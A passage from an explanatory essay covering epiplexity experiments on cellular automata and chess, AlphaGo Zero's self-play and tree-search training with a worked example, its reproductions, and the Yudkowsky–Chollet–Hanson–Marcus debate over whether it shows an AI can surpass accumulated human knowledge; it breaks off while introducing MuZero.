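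Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, point out that this subtraction is only a heuristic, because it does not yield a code for the network alone. In their more rigorous method, a teacher network trains on the real data and a student network generates candidate examples. The teacher selects among the candidates, and the student trains on the selected ones. Someone with a copy of the student can regenerate the same candidates, so a description of the student needs to record only the selections, which take few bits wherever the two networks agree. As in Ashby's account of problem solving, the information lies in the selection. The original epiplexity experiments used both methods. The subtraction usually gave values several times larger, but the two methods mostly ranked data sets in a similar order.

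### Three rules and 64 cells

The group's main test of whether computation can create structure used elementary cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, and a rule gives the middle cell's new value for each combination, so eight bits specify a rule and there are 256 possible rules.

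The experimenters started with rows of 64 cells, applied a rule for 48 steps, and trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the final row from the first. For each of three rules, they estimated how much structure and how much randomness a data set of 100 million predicted cells contained. The programs that generated the data were almost identical, but the results were very different.

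| Rule | New value of a cell | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | Very high | Almost none |
| 54 | Its own value, flipped if either neighbour is 1 | Medium | High |

Under rule 15 the pattern only moves sideways and changes sign at each step, and the networks learned this quickly. Under rule 30 they never predicted the final rows better than chance. Under rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly with more training. This rule produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide, and a network can learn their behaviors one at a time.

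The experiment supports the claim that a short program can give a learner a lot to learn, and that the amount depends on what the program computes, not on its length. But it measures something narrower than the formal definition, which allows any program that is fast enough. A program that applied rule 30 for 48 steps would predict every final row exactly with only $48 \times 64 = 3{,}072$ cell updates per row, much less work than the larger networks did. By the formal definition, all three data sets should therefore have little structure and little randomness. The high values describe what transformers learn when they have to predict the last row in one go. The group acknowledged that using one kind of network and one training method introduces error, but expected large differences between data sets to remain.

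In another experiment, Finzi's group ran rule 54 for 64 steps and compared networks that predicted the final row directly with networks that also wrote out the row after every four steps. With little computing power, direct prediction gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity rose as computing power increased. Above a certain threshold, the step-by-step networks suddenly gave the shorter description and the epiplexity dropped, probably because they had found the simple rule and could apply it repeatedly. Complicated knowledge about moving patterns had made up for a lack of computing power. The group uses this as a model of emergence, in which an observer without enough computing power to simulate a system must learn a richer set of concepts than its basic laws contain. They formally defined such systems but did not prove that the Game of Life, their standard example, meets the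 definition.

No comparable shortcut is known for Go. A human or a network that has learned which shapes of stones tend to survive is in the same position as the direct predictors, and brute force would need far more computation than any computer can perform to make that knowledge unnecessary.

### Learning more than the generating process used

In 2019 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested a counterexample to the related argument that a learner trained to predict can at best reproduce the process that generated its data. To predict the murderer's name at the end of a detective story, a reader has to work it out from the clues. But the author may have chosen the murderer first and then invented the clues, in which case he or she never needed to make that inference.

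Finzi's group built two small versions of this situation. In the first, they applied rule 30 for four steps to a row of 32 cells and hid up to five of the starting cells from the network. Generating the data takes only the rule, but predicting it as well as possible requires considering what the hidden cells could have been, and each additional hidden cell doubles the number of possibilities. The networks reached the best possible loss, but the amount of training needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. The estimated epiplexity also increased as more cells were hidden.

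The second version used sequences built from eight different symbols, in which the probability of each symbol depends on the one before. The networks saw part of the table of probabilities, followed by a sequence of 512 symbols. To predict well, they had to use the visible entries and estimate the missing ones by counting which symbols had followed which. The program that generated the sequences did no such counting, but the networks learned to do it. Their epiplexity was highest when part of the table was visible and part was hidden, because they then needed both methods.

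These results refute the general claim that a learner cannot acquire a procedure that was absent from the process that generated its data. They come from cases where the experimenters knew the best possible predictions in advance. The group also thinks it likely, but has not proved, that there is no fixed limit on how much longer the best model can be than the program that generated the data, even when the model has more time than that program.

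### Structure and usefulness

A program can learn a lot that is of no use, but the group has evidence, partly from chess, that learning more structure helps on new tasks. They trained networks on human games from the website Lichess in two formats. One listed the moves and then the final position, and the other listed the final position first. By Shannon's measure, both formats contain the same information. But working out the final position from the moves is routine, while recovering the moves from the position takes inference, so the second format was harder to predict. It also had higher epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples, the two sets of networks solved chess puzzles about equally well, but those trained on the second format were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

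Comparisons across data sets support this. Text had more epiplexity than chess games, and small images had the least, since over 99 percent of their information was unpredictable detail in the pixels. This may help explain why training on text improves performance on so many other tasks. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) tested the measure on 26 programs that generate artificial training data. Networks trained on data with higher epiplexity tended to predict Wikipedia text better after brief further training, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between epiplexity and prediction error. The amount of unpredictable information in the data had almost no correlation with later performance (−0.08). However, the measure was worse at comparing similar programs. In two of the three searches for better programs on this text, an earlier version had more epiplexity than the final one but led to worse predictions.

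In *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, Li (2026) constructed a case where the ranking fails. Each artificial sequence had a long background pattern and a short ending with a clue to the correct answer. Data set A had an elaborate, highly regular background, but its clues were useful in 10 percent of sequences. Data set B had a simpler background, and its clues were useful in 95 percent. The test changed the background but kept the meaning of the clues. A score meant to reflect total learned structure always ranked A higher, but the network trained on B gave more accurate answers in two of three runs.

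Li's score depended almost entirely on how low the loss became rather than on the area under the curve, so the experiment does not test the usual estimate of epiplexity. A low final loss may mean only that the data were easy. But Li's general argument does not depend on the score. Any measure of total structure can favour data rich in irrelevant patterns, because it ignores the later task. Finzi's group had also warned that high epiplexity does not guarantee better results on any particular task. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) nevertheless develops the measure into a way to choose training data, with estimates that researchers can update during training.

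### AlphaZero as an unmeasured example

The group used AlphaZero as a motivating example. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and the training program is short, yet the networks contain tens of millions of adjustable numbers, and the group attributes the information in them to the computation. They did not measure that information. Their chess experiments used games between people, and their loss-curve method suits data from a fixed source. In self-play the source changes as the program improves, so changes in the loss would partly reflect the changing games.

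Their theorems do not fill this gap. The one that guarantees structure for observers with limited time shows only that, for suitable data of $n$ bits, epiplexity grows at least in proportion to $\log n$. The base-2 logarithm of a trillion is about 40, so the guaranteed amount is tiny compared with a trained network. The proof also shows that such data exist but does not identify any, and the data come from a program with a long secret key built into it. The theorem therefore does not prove that a short program, such as the rules of Go plus a training procedure, can generate a large amount of structure.

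The work undermines the step from the two classical theorems to a limit on learning, because those theorems hold for observers with unlimited time, which no learner has. But a program that played only random games against itself and learned to predict them would also extract structure from the rules, without becoming a strong player. To learn which moves are good, a program needs training that favours better play. AlphaGo Zero's training did this by combining tree search with the scoring of finished games.

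## How did AlphaGo Zero improve without human games?

AlphaGo Zero's training repeats one cycle. The program plays games against itself, searching ahead before every move. Its network then trains to predict the moves the search favoured and the results of the games. If the retrained network plays better than the old one, it generates the next games. David Silver, Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues described the procedure in *Mastering the Game of Go Without Human Knowledge* (*Nature*, October 2017).

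### One network with two outputs

A single neural network provides both the policy and the value estimate:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s).$$

Here $s$ is the position and $\theta$ stands for all the network's adjustable numbers. The list $\mathbf{p}$ contains 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The value estimate $v$ is from the perspective of the player to move.

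The network receives the position as 17 grids of zeros and ones, each the size of the board. Eight grids mark the current player's stones now and at the seven previous steps, eight do the same for the opponent's stones, and one shows whether Black or White is to move. The network needs the history because Go forbids repeating a position, so a move can be legal in one game and illegal in another with the same stones on the board. It needs the player's colour because White gets extra points.

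The earlier AlphaGo had a more complicated design with three networks, according to Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). Two had learned from human games. The slower one picked the human expert's move 57 percent of the time and took three milliseconds, while the faster one picked it 24 percent of the time and took two microseconds. The third estimated who was winning. AlphaGo judged a position by averaging this estimate with the result of a quick game that the fast network played to the end. AlphaGo Zero plays no quick games and relies on its estimate $v$ alone.

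### How the search uses the network

Before each move in self-play, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each starts at the current position and follows moves through a tree of positions the program has already examined, until it reaches a new one. The network evaluates the new position once, and the program adds it to the tree. Most simulations stop long before a game would end, although *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls them simulated games.

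The program then carries the value back along the path and updates the average for every move on it. It reverses the sign at each turn, because a position that is good for one player is bad for the other. If a simulation reaches the end of a game, the program uses the actual result instead of the network's estimate.

At each position $s$ along the path, the simulation takes the move $a$ with the highest score

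$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move. $P(s,a)$ is the network's prior probability for the move. $N(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that have included the move, and the sum under the square root is the total of these counts over all moves from this position. The constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets the weight of the second part of the formula.

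The second part is an exploration bonus. It is large for moves to which the network assigns a high probability, and it shrinks as the program tries them. The square root keeps growing, so the program eventually returns to a move it has not tried for a long time. Early in a search, the prior probabilities mostly determine which moves the program tries, but later the average values matter more.

When the simulations are finished, the program turns the visit counts at the current position into a new set of probabilities:

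$$\pi_a = \frac{N(s,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/\tau}}.$$

The number $\tau$ controls how much the program varies its moves. For the first 30 moves of a self-play game, $\tau$ is 1, so a move with 80 percent of the visits has an 80 percent chance of being played. This stops the games from all following the same opening. After move 30, $\tau$ is close to zero, and the program almost always plays the most visited move. The program also adds random noise to the prior probabilities at the start of each search, so that a move to which the network wrongly gives a low probability still has some chance of a visit.

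### An example with three moves

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the search has visited them 100 times in total. The numbers in this example are invented, and the exploration constant is 1.

| Move | Prior probability | Visits | Average value | Exploration bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 16 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.3 | 80 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
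| C | 0.1 | 4 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.43 |

The network gave A the highest probability, but the positions after B turned out to be better, so B got most of the visits. The final scores are almost equal because the search next visits the move with the highest score, and each visit shrinks that move's bonus.

With $\tau = 1$, the visits give the training target $\boldsymbol{\pi} = (0.16, 0.80, 0.04)$, compared with the network's own $\mathbf{p} = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$. Training measures the mismatch as a cross-entropy:

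$$-\boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} = -0.16 \ln 0.6 - 0.80 \ln 0.3 - 0.04 \ln 0.1 \approx 1.14.$$

For this target, the lowest possible value is about 0.60, which the network would reach if its probabilities matched the target exactly.

The network calculates its probabilities from a raw score for each move. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to these scores is $\mathbf{p} - \boldsymbol{\pi}$, here $(0.44, -0.50, 0.06)$. Training moves the scores against the slope, so it lowers A's score, raises B's, and lowers C's slightly. A single step of size 1 on the raw scores would change the probabilities to about $(0.396, 0.507, 0.097)$, making B the most probable move.

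Actual training steps are much smaller. They change numbers in the network that affect its output for every position, so it also becomes more likely to suggest moves like B in similar positions that it has never searched. When a later search reaches one of those positions, it wastes fewer visits on moves like A and can look further ahead.

The new target is better than the old policy if the search's values are accurate. Choosing moves with the new probabilities instead of the old ones raises the average value from 0.19 to 0.34, which corresponds to raising the chance of winning from about 60 percent to 67 percent.

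Visit counts are still an imperfect guide to which move is better. C has a higher average value than A, but it received only a quarter as many visits because its prior probability was low, and the target reduces its probability from 0.10 to 0.04. If the averages stayed the same, further simulations would go mostly to B, and A would still have more visits than C.

### What finished games add

The search supplies a target for the policy, and the finished game supplies one for the value estimate. Training minimises the sum

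$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\|\theta\|^2.$$

In the first term, $z$ is the result of the game for the player to move. The middle term is the cross-entropy from the example. The last term penalises large numbers in the network, a common way to make it less likely to memorise individual positions. Its constant $c$ is unrelated to exploration.

AlphaGo Zero labels every position in a game with that game's result, even if the eventual loser was winning at the time and blundered later. One result is therefore weak evidence about any one position, but minimizing the squared error over many games averages out such blunders. If the player to move wins 70 out of 100 games from similar positions, the best value estimate is $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

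Without the first term, only the few simulations that reached the end of a game would connect the value estimates to the rules. If the network overrated a kind of position, the search would steer toward it, the policy would learn to do the same, and the mistake could last indefinitely. The first term corrects this because when the program reaches such positions and loses, the next round of training lowers their estimated value.

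### Why the search is better than the network

The improvement depends on the search choosing better moves than the network would choose alone. It usually does, because the network alone evaluates only the current position, while the search combines evaluations of many later positions, which are often easier to judge. A player who can't tell whether a group of stones will survive may see the answer ten moves later, when the opponent has captured the group.

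Averaging many of the network's estimates during the search also helps. In their later paper on AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues argue that the errors in these estimates tend to cancel. Traditional chess programs instead assume that each side plays its best move at every step, which can carry the largest error in the search tree back to the current position.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) classifies the whole procedure as generalised policy iteration, a method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. In its exact form, this method comes with a guarantee. Let $V(s)$ be the expected result from position $s$ under the old policy, and let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected result if the player makes move $a$ first and follows the old policy afterwards. If a new policy $\pi'$ satisfies

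$$\sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\, Q^*(s,a) \ge V(s)$$

in every position, then it does at least as well as the old one from every position against the same opponent. The three-move example satisfies this condition in one position, if the invented averages are exact.

AlphaGo Zero does not have the guarantee, because its search only estimates the values, its network imitates the search imperfectly, and its opponent changes as the program improves. A version could learn to beat its predecessor while forgetting how to beat an older one. But Plaat notes that in experiments AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly, without the oscillations and forgetting that had troubled earlier attempts at self-play. He credits the very large number of games, the small training steps, and drawing positions at random from many games instead of training on one game after another.

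Self-play can also improve a policy without search. Part of the earlier AlphaGo's training made moves from games it won more likely and moves from games it lost less likely. According to Plaat, the resulting network beat Pachi, a conventional Go program, in 85 percent of games without looking ahead, while a network that had only imitated people won 11 percent. But that method applies one result to every move in a game, good or bad, whereas AlphaGo Zero's search gives the network a separate target for each move.

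The network probably learns to judge positions at the end of the game first, then earlier ones. At the start of training, the moves are random and the value estimates are useless, but the rules still determine who won each game, so the network can soon learn to recognize a won final position. Searches from slightly earlier positions then reach positions the network can judge, which leads to better moves and more informative results. This process repeats with earlier and earlier positions, back toward the opening. Plaat compares this to a school curriculum because the problems become harder as the program improves.

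### The two training runs

In each round, the best player so far generated 25,000 games. The network trained on batches of 2,048 positions drawn from the most recent 500,000 games. At regular intervals, the new version played 400 games against the current best player and took its place if it won more than 55 percent. A player of equal strength would pass this test about 2 percent of the time. The test was not essential, since AlphaZero later learned without it.

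DeepMind trained the program from scratch twice, with a larger network the second time. Each network consisted mainly of residual blocks, which are pairs of layers whose output is added to their input. This design makes very deep networks easier to train.

| | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | About 3 days | About 40 days |
| Games of self-play | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Residual blocks | 20 | 40 |
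| Training steps | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
| Match | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

The program from the short run overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, in rating after 36 hours, and the two played their match after 72 hours. Each side had two hours of thinking time per game. AlphaGo Zero ran on a single machine with four of Google's specialised AI chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48 spread over many machines.

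AlphaGo Master was a tougher opponent that had won all 60 of its online games against professional players in January 2017. It used almost the same learning method and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but it had started by imitating human games, and its input included features that people had designed.

DeepMind also rated the programs on the Elo scale, which chess players use. A player rated $d$ points above an opponent has an expected score of

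$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

With five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero from the long training run was rated 5,185, compared with 4,858 for AlphaGo Master and 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. Its 327-point lead over AlphaGo Master corresponds to an expected 87 wins in 100 games, close to the 89 it won with more thinking time.

When the network played its highest-probability move without search, the rating fell to 3,055. That was only slightly below the 3,144 of the first published AlphaGo, which did use search and had beaten the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. So the network had learned a great deal of what earlier searches had found. But even after 29 million games, search still added more than 2,000 points, and as long as such a gap remains, search can provide better targets for training the network.

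The 100–0 result doesn't measure the benefit of giving up human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. DeepMind compared network designs by training them on the same set of self-play games. Plaat reports that switching to residual blocks added over 600 Elo points, and that combining the policy and value estimates in one network added about 600 more. Such gains don't simply add up across different programs, but 1,200 points is a large share of the 1,446 that separated AlphaGo Lee from the version of AlphaGo Zero trained in the long run.

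### The network trained on human games

For a fairer comparison, DeepMind trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of strong human players, using games from an online Go server, and gave it the same kind of search. This program played better than the self-play program at first and remained better at predicting the moves of human professionals. But the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours of training and ended up much stronger.

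Predicting human moves and playing well are therefore different skills. Where strong players share a mistaken preference, a network trained to imitate them predicts better by repeating the mistake. Self-play training doesn't reward matching human moves, so a professional's choice becomes more likely only if the search gives it a higher probability than the network did.

Satinder Singh, a computer scientist who wrote a commentary on the paper for *Nature*, concluded that reinforcement learning can produce far stronger programs than methods that rely on human expertise, according to a passage quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017). The experiment supports this when the comparison is with a program that only imitates people. It doesn't show that starting from human games is harmful, because the human-trained network never went on to self-play.

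AlphaGo Master started from human games, continued with self-play, and lost to AlphaGo Zero. It also used human-designed features, and its training differed in other ways, so its loss does not show what effect the human games had. They might have left AlphaGo Master with habits that self-play never removed.

Plaat makes the stronger claim that self-play is faster than learning from human games because it offers easy problems before hard ones. He notes that AlphaGo took weeks or months to train, while AlphaGo Zero took days. But the two programs had different networks and ran on different hardware. In the comparison with matched networks, learning from human games was ahead early on, although the lead didn't last.

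### The openings it found and dropped

Go players learn joseki, standard sequences of moves for the corners of the board that generations of professionals have worked out. AlphaGo Zero discovered several of them during the short run. The *Nature* paper tracks five, which Plaat describes as ranging from a beginner's opening to more difficult patterns with the stones further apart.

The program's preferred moves kept changing. At one stage it often played a weak corner move, and ten hours later it favoured a better sequence. It began to play some human joseki regularly, then used them less as it found alternatives. By the end it preferred variations human players had not known. This doesn't prove that the abandoned joseki are mistakes, since a small difference in estimated value is enough to change which move the search visits most.

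The self-play games also show the order in which the program learned. After three hours, it was greedily capturing stones, like a human beginner. After 19 hours, it had learned the basics of surrounding territory and keeping groups of stones alive. After 70 hours, it played balanced games with several battles going on at once.

AlphaGo Zero understood ladders only late in training, although human beginners learn about them in their first lessons. A ladder is a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture a fleeing group, and it can zigzag across the whole board. Ladders may be harder for a network that builds its representation of the board from small local patterns than for a person who can follow the line of stones by eye.

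Mok Jin-seok, who directed the South Korean national team, had the impression from only a few games that AlphaGo Zero played more like a human than earlier versions had. AlphaZero later found all twelve of the most common human chess openings on its own. Neither program trained on human games, so they could not have copied these moves. They found some of the same moves as people because they were playing by the same rules.

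### Reproductions outside DeepMind

DeepMind did not release AlphaGo Zero's code or trained networks, but others built similar systems from the published details and some assumptions of their own, as *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) recounts. The closest copy was Leela Zero, which the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released a week after the *Nature* paper. Volunteers ran it on their own computers and sent the self-play games to a central server. Its first public network, in November 2017, had a single layer, and its last, in February 2021, had 40 residual blocks, like the network from AlphaGo Zero's long run. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) reports that ELF OpenGo, a reimplementation by Facebook, reached superhuman strength after two weeks on 2,000 graphics processors. It won all 20 games against top human players.

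These projects make it very unlikely that AlphaGo Zero's success depended on an undisclosed trick or on human games accidentally included in its training. Plaat writes that reproducing AlphaGo Zero took a lot of experimenting, because many settings have to be right and the published paper does not always explain its choices.

But much of this computation was avoidable. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) estimates that training ELF OpenGo took the equivalent of about 74 years on a single graphics processor. The paper's program, KataGo, surpassed ELF OpenGo with about 1.4 processor-years, roughly a fiftieth as much. KataGo still learned from self-play, but it combined new training techniques with ideas from older Go programs. One of these methods trains the network to predict later moves as well as the next one, so it learns more from each game.

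## Does AlphaGo Zero refute the impossibility claim?

The reproductions leave little doubt that AlphaGo Zero became superhuman without human games. Yudkowsky concluded from this that no general law stops a single system from surpassing what a civilisation has accumulated, and the evidence for this is good. He also concluded that a program might do for reasoning in general what AlphaGo Zero did for Go, which is much less certain.

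### The argument in steps

In October 2017, Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo Zero had "entirely discarded" the human edifice of Go knowledge and played better as a result. In December, in the MIRI reply, he used the same observation against Chollet. Together the two pieces give this argument:

1. Human skill at Go depends on a store of past games and on teachers. Even the most talented person could not reinvent the strategy of Go alone and then beat the best players.
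2. AlphaGo Zero trained without that store.
3. After three days it played better than the people who had learned from the store.
4. Therefore no general law prevents a self-contained system from surpassing accumulated human knowledge.
5. Anyone who thinks that general reasoning is an exception must say what makes it one.

The first premise is hard to doubt, although nobody has tested it by experiment. The evidence for the third premise is indirect but strong, because AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the program that had beaten Lee Sedol.

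One counterexample refutes a general law, so step 4 follows if the premises are true. But Chollet never stated the law in this form. Yudkowsky formulates it for him in the MIRI reply, as the claim that on any problem where human civilisation has made a great effort, no single agent can get significantly further on its own. Chollet needs something like this to get from the slow growth of human knowledge to the claim that one AI could not quickly build a better one. Refuting it undermines his argument, but his conclusion could still be true. Yudkowsky accepts this and says he is judging Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an intelligence explosion.

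Yudkowsky points out that Deep Blue had already refuted the law. He also mentions an online game in which Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together, which suggests that human brains don't combine very efficiently. But Kasparov had studied earlier masters, and Deep Blue's engineers had built chess knowledge into their machine, so a defender of Chollet could say that both relied on civilisation's accumulated knowledge. That defence doesn't work for AlphaGo Zero's knowledge of how to play.

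AlphaGo Zero doesn't rule out that AI depends on civilisation for knowledge of how to build a learner. Civilisation produced the neural networks, learning methods and chips, and a team at DeepMind put them together. "Self-contained" in step 4 can therefore only mean that the program needed no further help from people once its training began. Chollet's conclusion is about an AI that builds a better AI, which AlphaGo Zero did not do.

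### Three days against several centuries

The speed matters to Yudkowsky because Chollet expects AI to improve at the pace of civilisation. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's October post estimated how much Go people have played compared with AlphaGo Zero. Assuming that 120 million serious players in history each played two games a day for 60 years, people have played about five trillion games. AlphaGo Zero played about five million in its short run, a millionth as many.

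The estimate is very rough, and it counts every game twice, once for each player. Another reader, who knew Go well, objected that the number of games is the wrong measure. Strong players also learn by solving Go problems, discussing games and working out variations in their heads. AlphaGo Zero also worked through a great many variations. At 1,600 simulations per move and about 200 moves per game, it ran roughly 1.6 trillion simulations in its shorter training run.

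Whether the program learned from less experience than humanity therefore depends on the unit used to measure experience. Elapsed time avoids this problem, and it is the relevant measure for judging how soon a system could overtake people.

### From Go to an "AGI Zero"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can handle about as wide a range of problems as a person can. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky imagines an "AGI Zero" that would surpass people at reasoning, scientific investigation and learning from papers and databases. He says he sees no strong reason why this could not happen, given that AlphaGo Zero surpassed human knowledge of Go.

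He supports this by placing learners on a scale that runs from Laplace's rule through AlphaGo Zero and people to Solomonoff induction. He sees no "sharp and utter distinction" between the problem AlphaGo Zero solves and the problem humans solve.

But the absence of a sharp boundary doesn't show that one training method works along the whole scale. AlphaGo Zero's method needs a great many attempts and a reliable score for each. Both could become gradually harder to get as problems become more general, until the method stopped working.

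The argument is also about the burden of proof. Yudkowsky is entitled to ask why anyone thinks a self-taught general AI is impossible, and he is right that no theorem settles the matter. But someone who predicts such a system has to give reasons too, and AlphaGo Zero provides few of them. Yudkowsky is cautious here, saying that the point could perhaps be countered but that, to his knowledge, nobody had yet done it.

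One candidate for the missing exception appears in the comments on Yudkowsky's October post, where a reader noted that most of what people know comes from other people. Someone who has never been to China and ignores what others report can't deduce facts about it from their own experience. In Go, by contrast, everything a player needs to know follows from the board and the rules.

Yudkowsky partly anticipated this in the post. He suggested that critics might now say the world contains many facts that are very hard to learn, even for an AI that thinks fast enough to pass centuries of human learning in three days. He asked them to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it. An AGI Zero that learned to read papers well could also get such facts from libraries. But it would then rely on facts people had recorded and surpass people only in how it used them, which is a weaker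 kind of independence than AlphaGo Zero had.

### Hanson's reply

Yudkowsky had aimed the October post at the economist Robin Hanson. The two had long disagreed about whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson expected powerful AI to depend on accumulated knowledge of particular fields and on special components from many companies. AlphaGo Zero seemed to count against that view, because one laboratory had built a very strong program with a single network and trained it without human games.

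Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more of the many simple, general tools in computer science. Computers sort lists far better than people do, and linear regression, which fits a line to data, often predicts better than people can. Yet these tools had not brought machines close to the breadth of human intelligence. Most practical software combines simple tools in such complicated ways that managing the complexity is the main difficulty. Hanson expected people to find more simple tools, but he doubted that AlphaGo Zero was the last one needed, or close to the last. He would look at broad systems, such as the human brain, for evidence about how complicated a broad intelligence has to be.

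None of this supports the general law in step 4. Hanson objects to generalizing from Go to everything else, and on that point his reply is convincing, because a program that does one task can't show how many parts a system needs to do thousands of tasks.

He may still have given AlphaGo Zero too little weight. When DeepMind simplified the original AlphaGo's design, the program got stronger. If skill always required complicated combinations, it should have got weaker.

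In another comment on Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo pointed to two later systems, GPT-2 and GPT-3, which are OpenAI language models with a simple, standard design. He noted that they beat many specialised programs without extra training for each task, and that GPT-3 improved on GPT-2 mainly by being larger. They are better evidence against Hanson than a Go program because they can do many kinds of task. But they learned from an enormous amount of human text. An AGI Zero would need GPT-3's breadth as well as the independence from accumulated human knowledge that AlphaGo Zero showed in a single game.

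### What the designers supplied

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, objected to a different claim. In the *Nature* paper, Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero as starting *tabula rasa*, as a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the slate was far from blank. He treats cognition as depending on four things:

$$\text{cognition} = f(a, r, k, e).$$

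Here $a$ stands for built-in algorithms, $r$ for built-in ways of representing things, $k$ for built-in knowledge and $e$ for experience. In a true blank slate, $r$ and $k$ would be zero, and $a$ would be little more than a rule for adjusting the network after each reward. AlphaGo Zero's designers gave it much more:

- **The rules of Go**, including how to score a finished game.
- **A perfect simulator.** During the search, it worked out the position after each imagined move, listed the legal replies and recognised when a game was over.
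- **Tree search.** The network did not have to discover that looking ahead is useful, because programmers had written the search.
- **A network suited to a grid.** Its convolutional layers look for the same small patterns everywhere on the board, so what the network learns about a shape in one corner also applies in the others.
- **The symmetries of the board.** Rotations and reflections turn any Go position into eight equivalent ones. Training used all eight, and the search showed the network one at random.
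- **Tuned settings.** DeepMind used an automatic optimisation method to adjust the search for Go.

Choosing these components also took expertise. Marcus notes that ten of the paper's seventeen authors had worked on the first AlphaGo paper, and that another was Fan Hui, the European champion. He contrasts AlphaGo Zero with an earlier DeepMind program that learned Atari video games from the screen pixels, the score and the available joystick moves, without built-in rules or tree search. Marcus suspects that the Atari program would have failed at Go, and concludes that AlphaGo Zero shows how much it helps to build in the right things.

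He is right that the program was not a blank slate, but Yudkowsky's second premise requires only that the program lacked the store of human play. Nothing on the list specifies which moves are good. A beginner who learns the rules, notices that the board looks the same from every side and tries to look ahead will still lose to any experienced player.

The objection is more damaging to the idea of an AGI Zero. DeepMind knew what to build in for Go, partly because researchers had worked on Go programs for decades. Researchers have not agreed on what to build in for general reasoning. Marcus proposes ten candidates, including representations of objects, a grasp of causality and the ability to weigh costs against benefits. When he presented them in a 2017 debate, the deep-learning researcher Yann LeCun replied that none of them had to be innate.

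Marcus also warns against generalising from a narrow success. A small set of built-in parts that is enough for one kind of task may be enough for similar tasks, but it is less likely to be enough for tasks that differ more. He admits that the positive side of his case is weaker, because nobody had systematically searched for the built-in knowledge that helps across many kinds of problem.

### What AlphaZero did without

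DeepMind soon showed that some of the items on the list were unnecessary. AlphaZero did not use the symmetries. It also used the same search settings for Go, chess and shogi, except that the amount of random exploration depended on the typical number of legal moves in each game. If the settings had contained much hidden Go expertise, they would probably not have worked so well in chess and shogi.

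Chess and shogi also suit the network less well. Silver and colleagues point out that in Go the same rules apply everywhere on the board, and that captures depend on neighbouring points. In chess, pawns move only forward and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. Even so, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, and Elmo, a leading shogi program, in less than two. It used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate its practice games. The fully trained programs then played matches of 100 games:

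| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | 60 | – | 40 |

Plaat considers AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-playing method can be both general and strong. Its success means that the counterexample in Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on a peculiarity of Go. The chess program Stockfish judged positions by features that human experts had designed and refined over decades, and AlphaZero surpassed it without them.

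The chess match was not a fair test of the two methods, though. One reader of Yudkowsky's post had doubted that a program like AlphaGo Zero could keep up with Stockfish on equal hardware. After the match, the same reader estimated that AlphaZero had used about 5,000 times as much processing power, which might have been enough to explain its margin of victory. This is a good reason to doubt that neural networks were the better way to play chess at the time, but it does not affect the conclusion that a program can become superhuman at chess without human chess knowledge.

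The Go result doesn't show that the symmetries were worthless either. AlphaZero trained on 21 million games of Go, compared with 4.9 million for the version of AlphaGo Zero it beat. More experience may have made up for the missing knowledge.

AlphaZero still needed people to describe each game to it. Its input for Go was 17 grids of numbers, but chess took 119 and shogi 362, because the input had to represent the type of each piece and special rules such as castling. Its search also used a perfect simulator of each game.

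### What MuZero learned and what it still received

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the simulator in the search. Their program, MuZero, uses three learned functions:

$$s^0 = h_\theta(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g_\theta(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (\mathbf{p}^k, v^k) = f_\theta(s^k).$$

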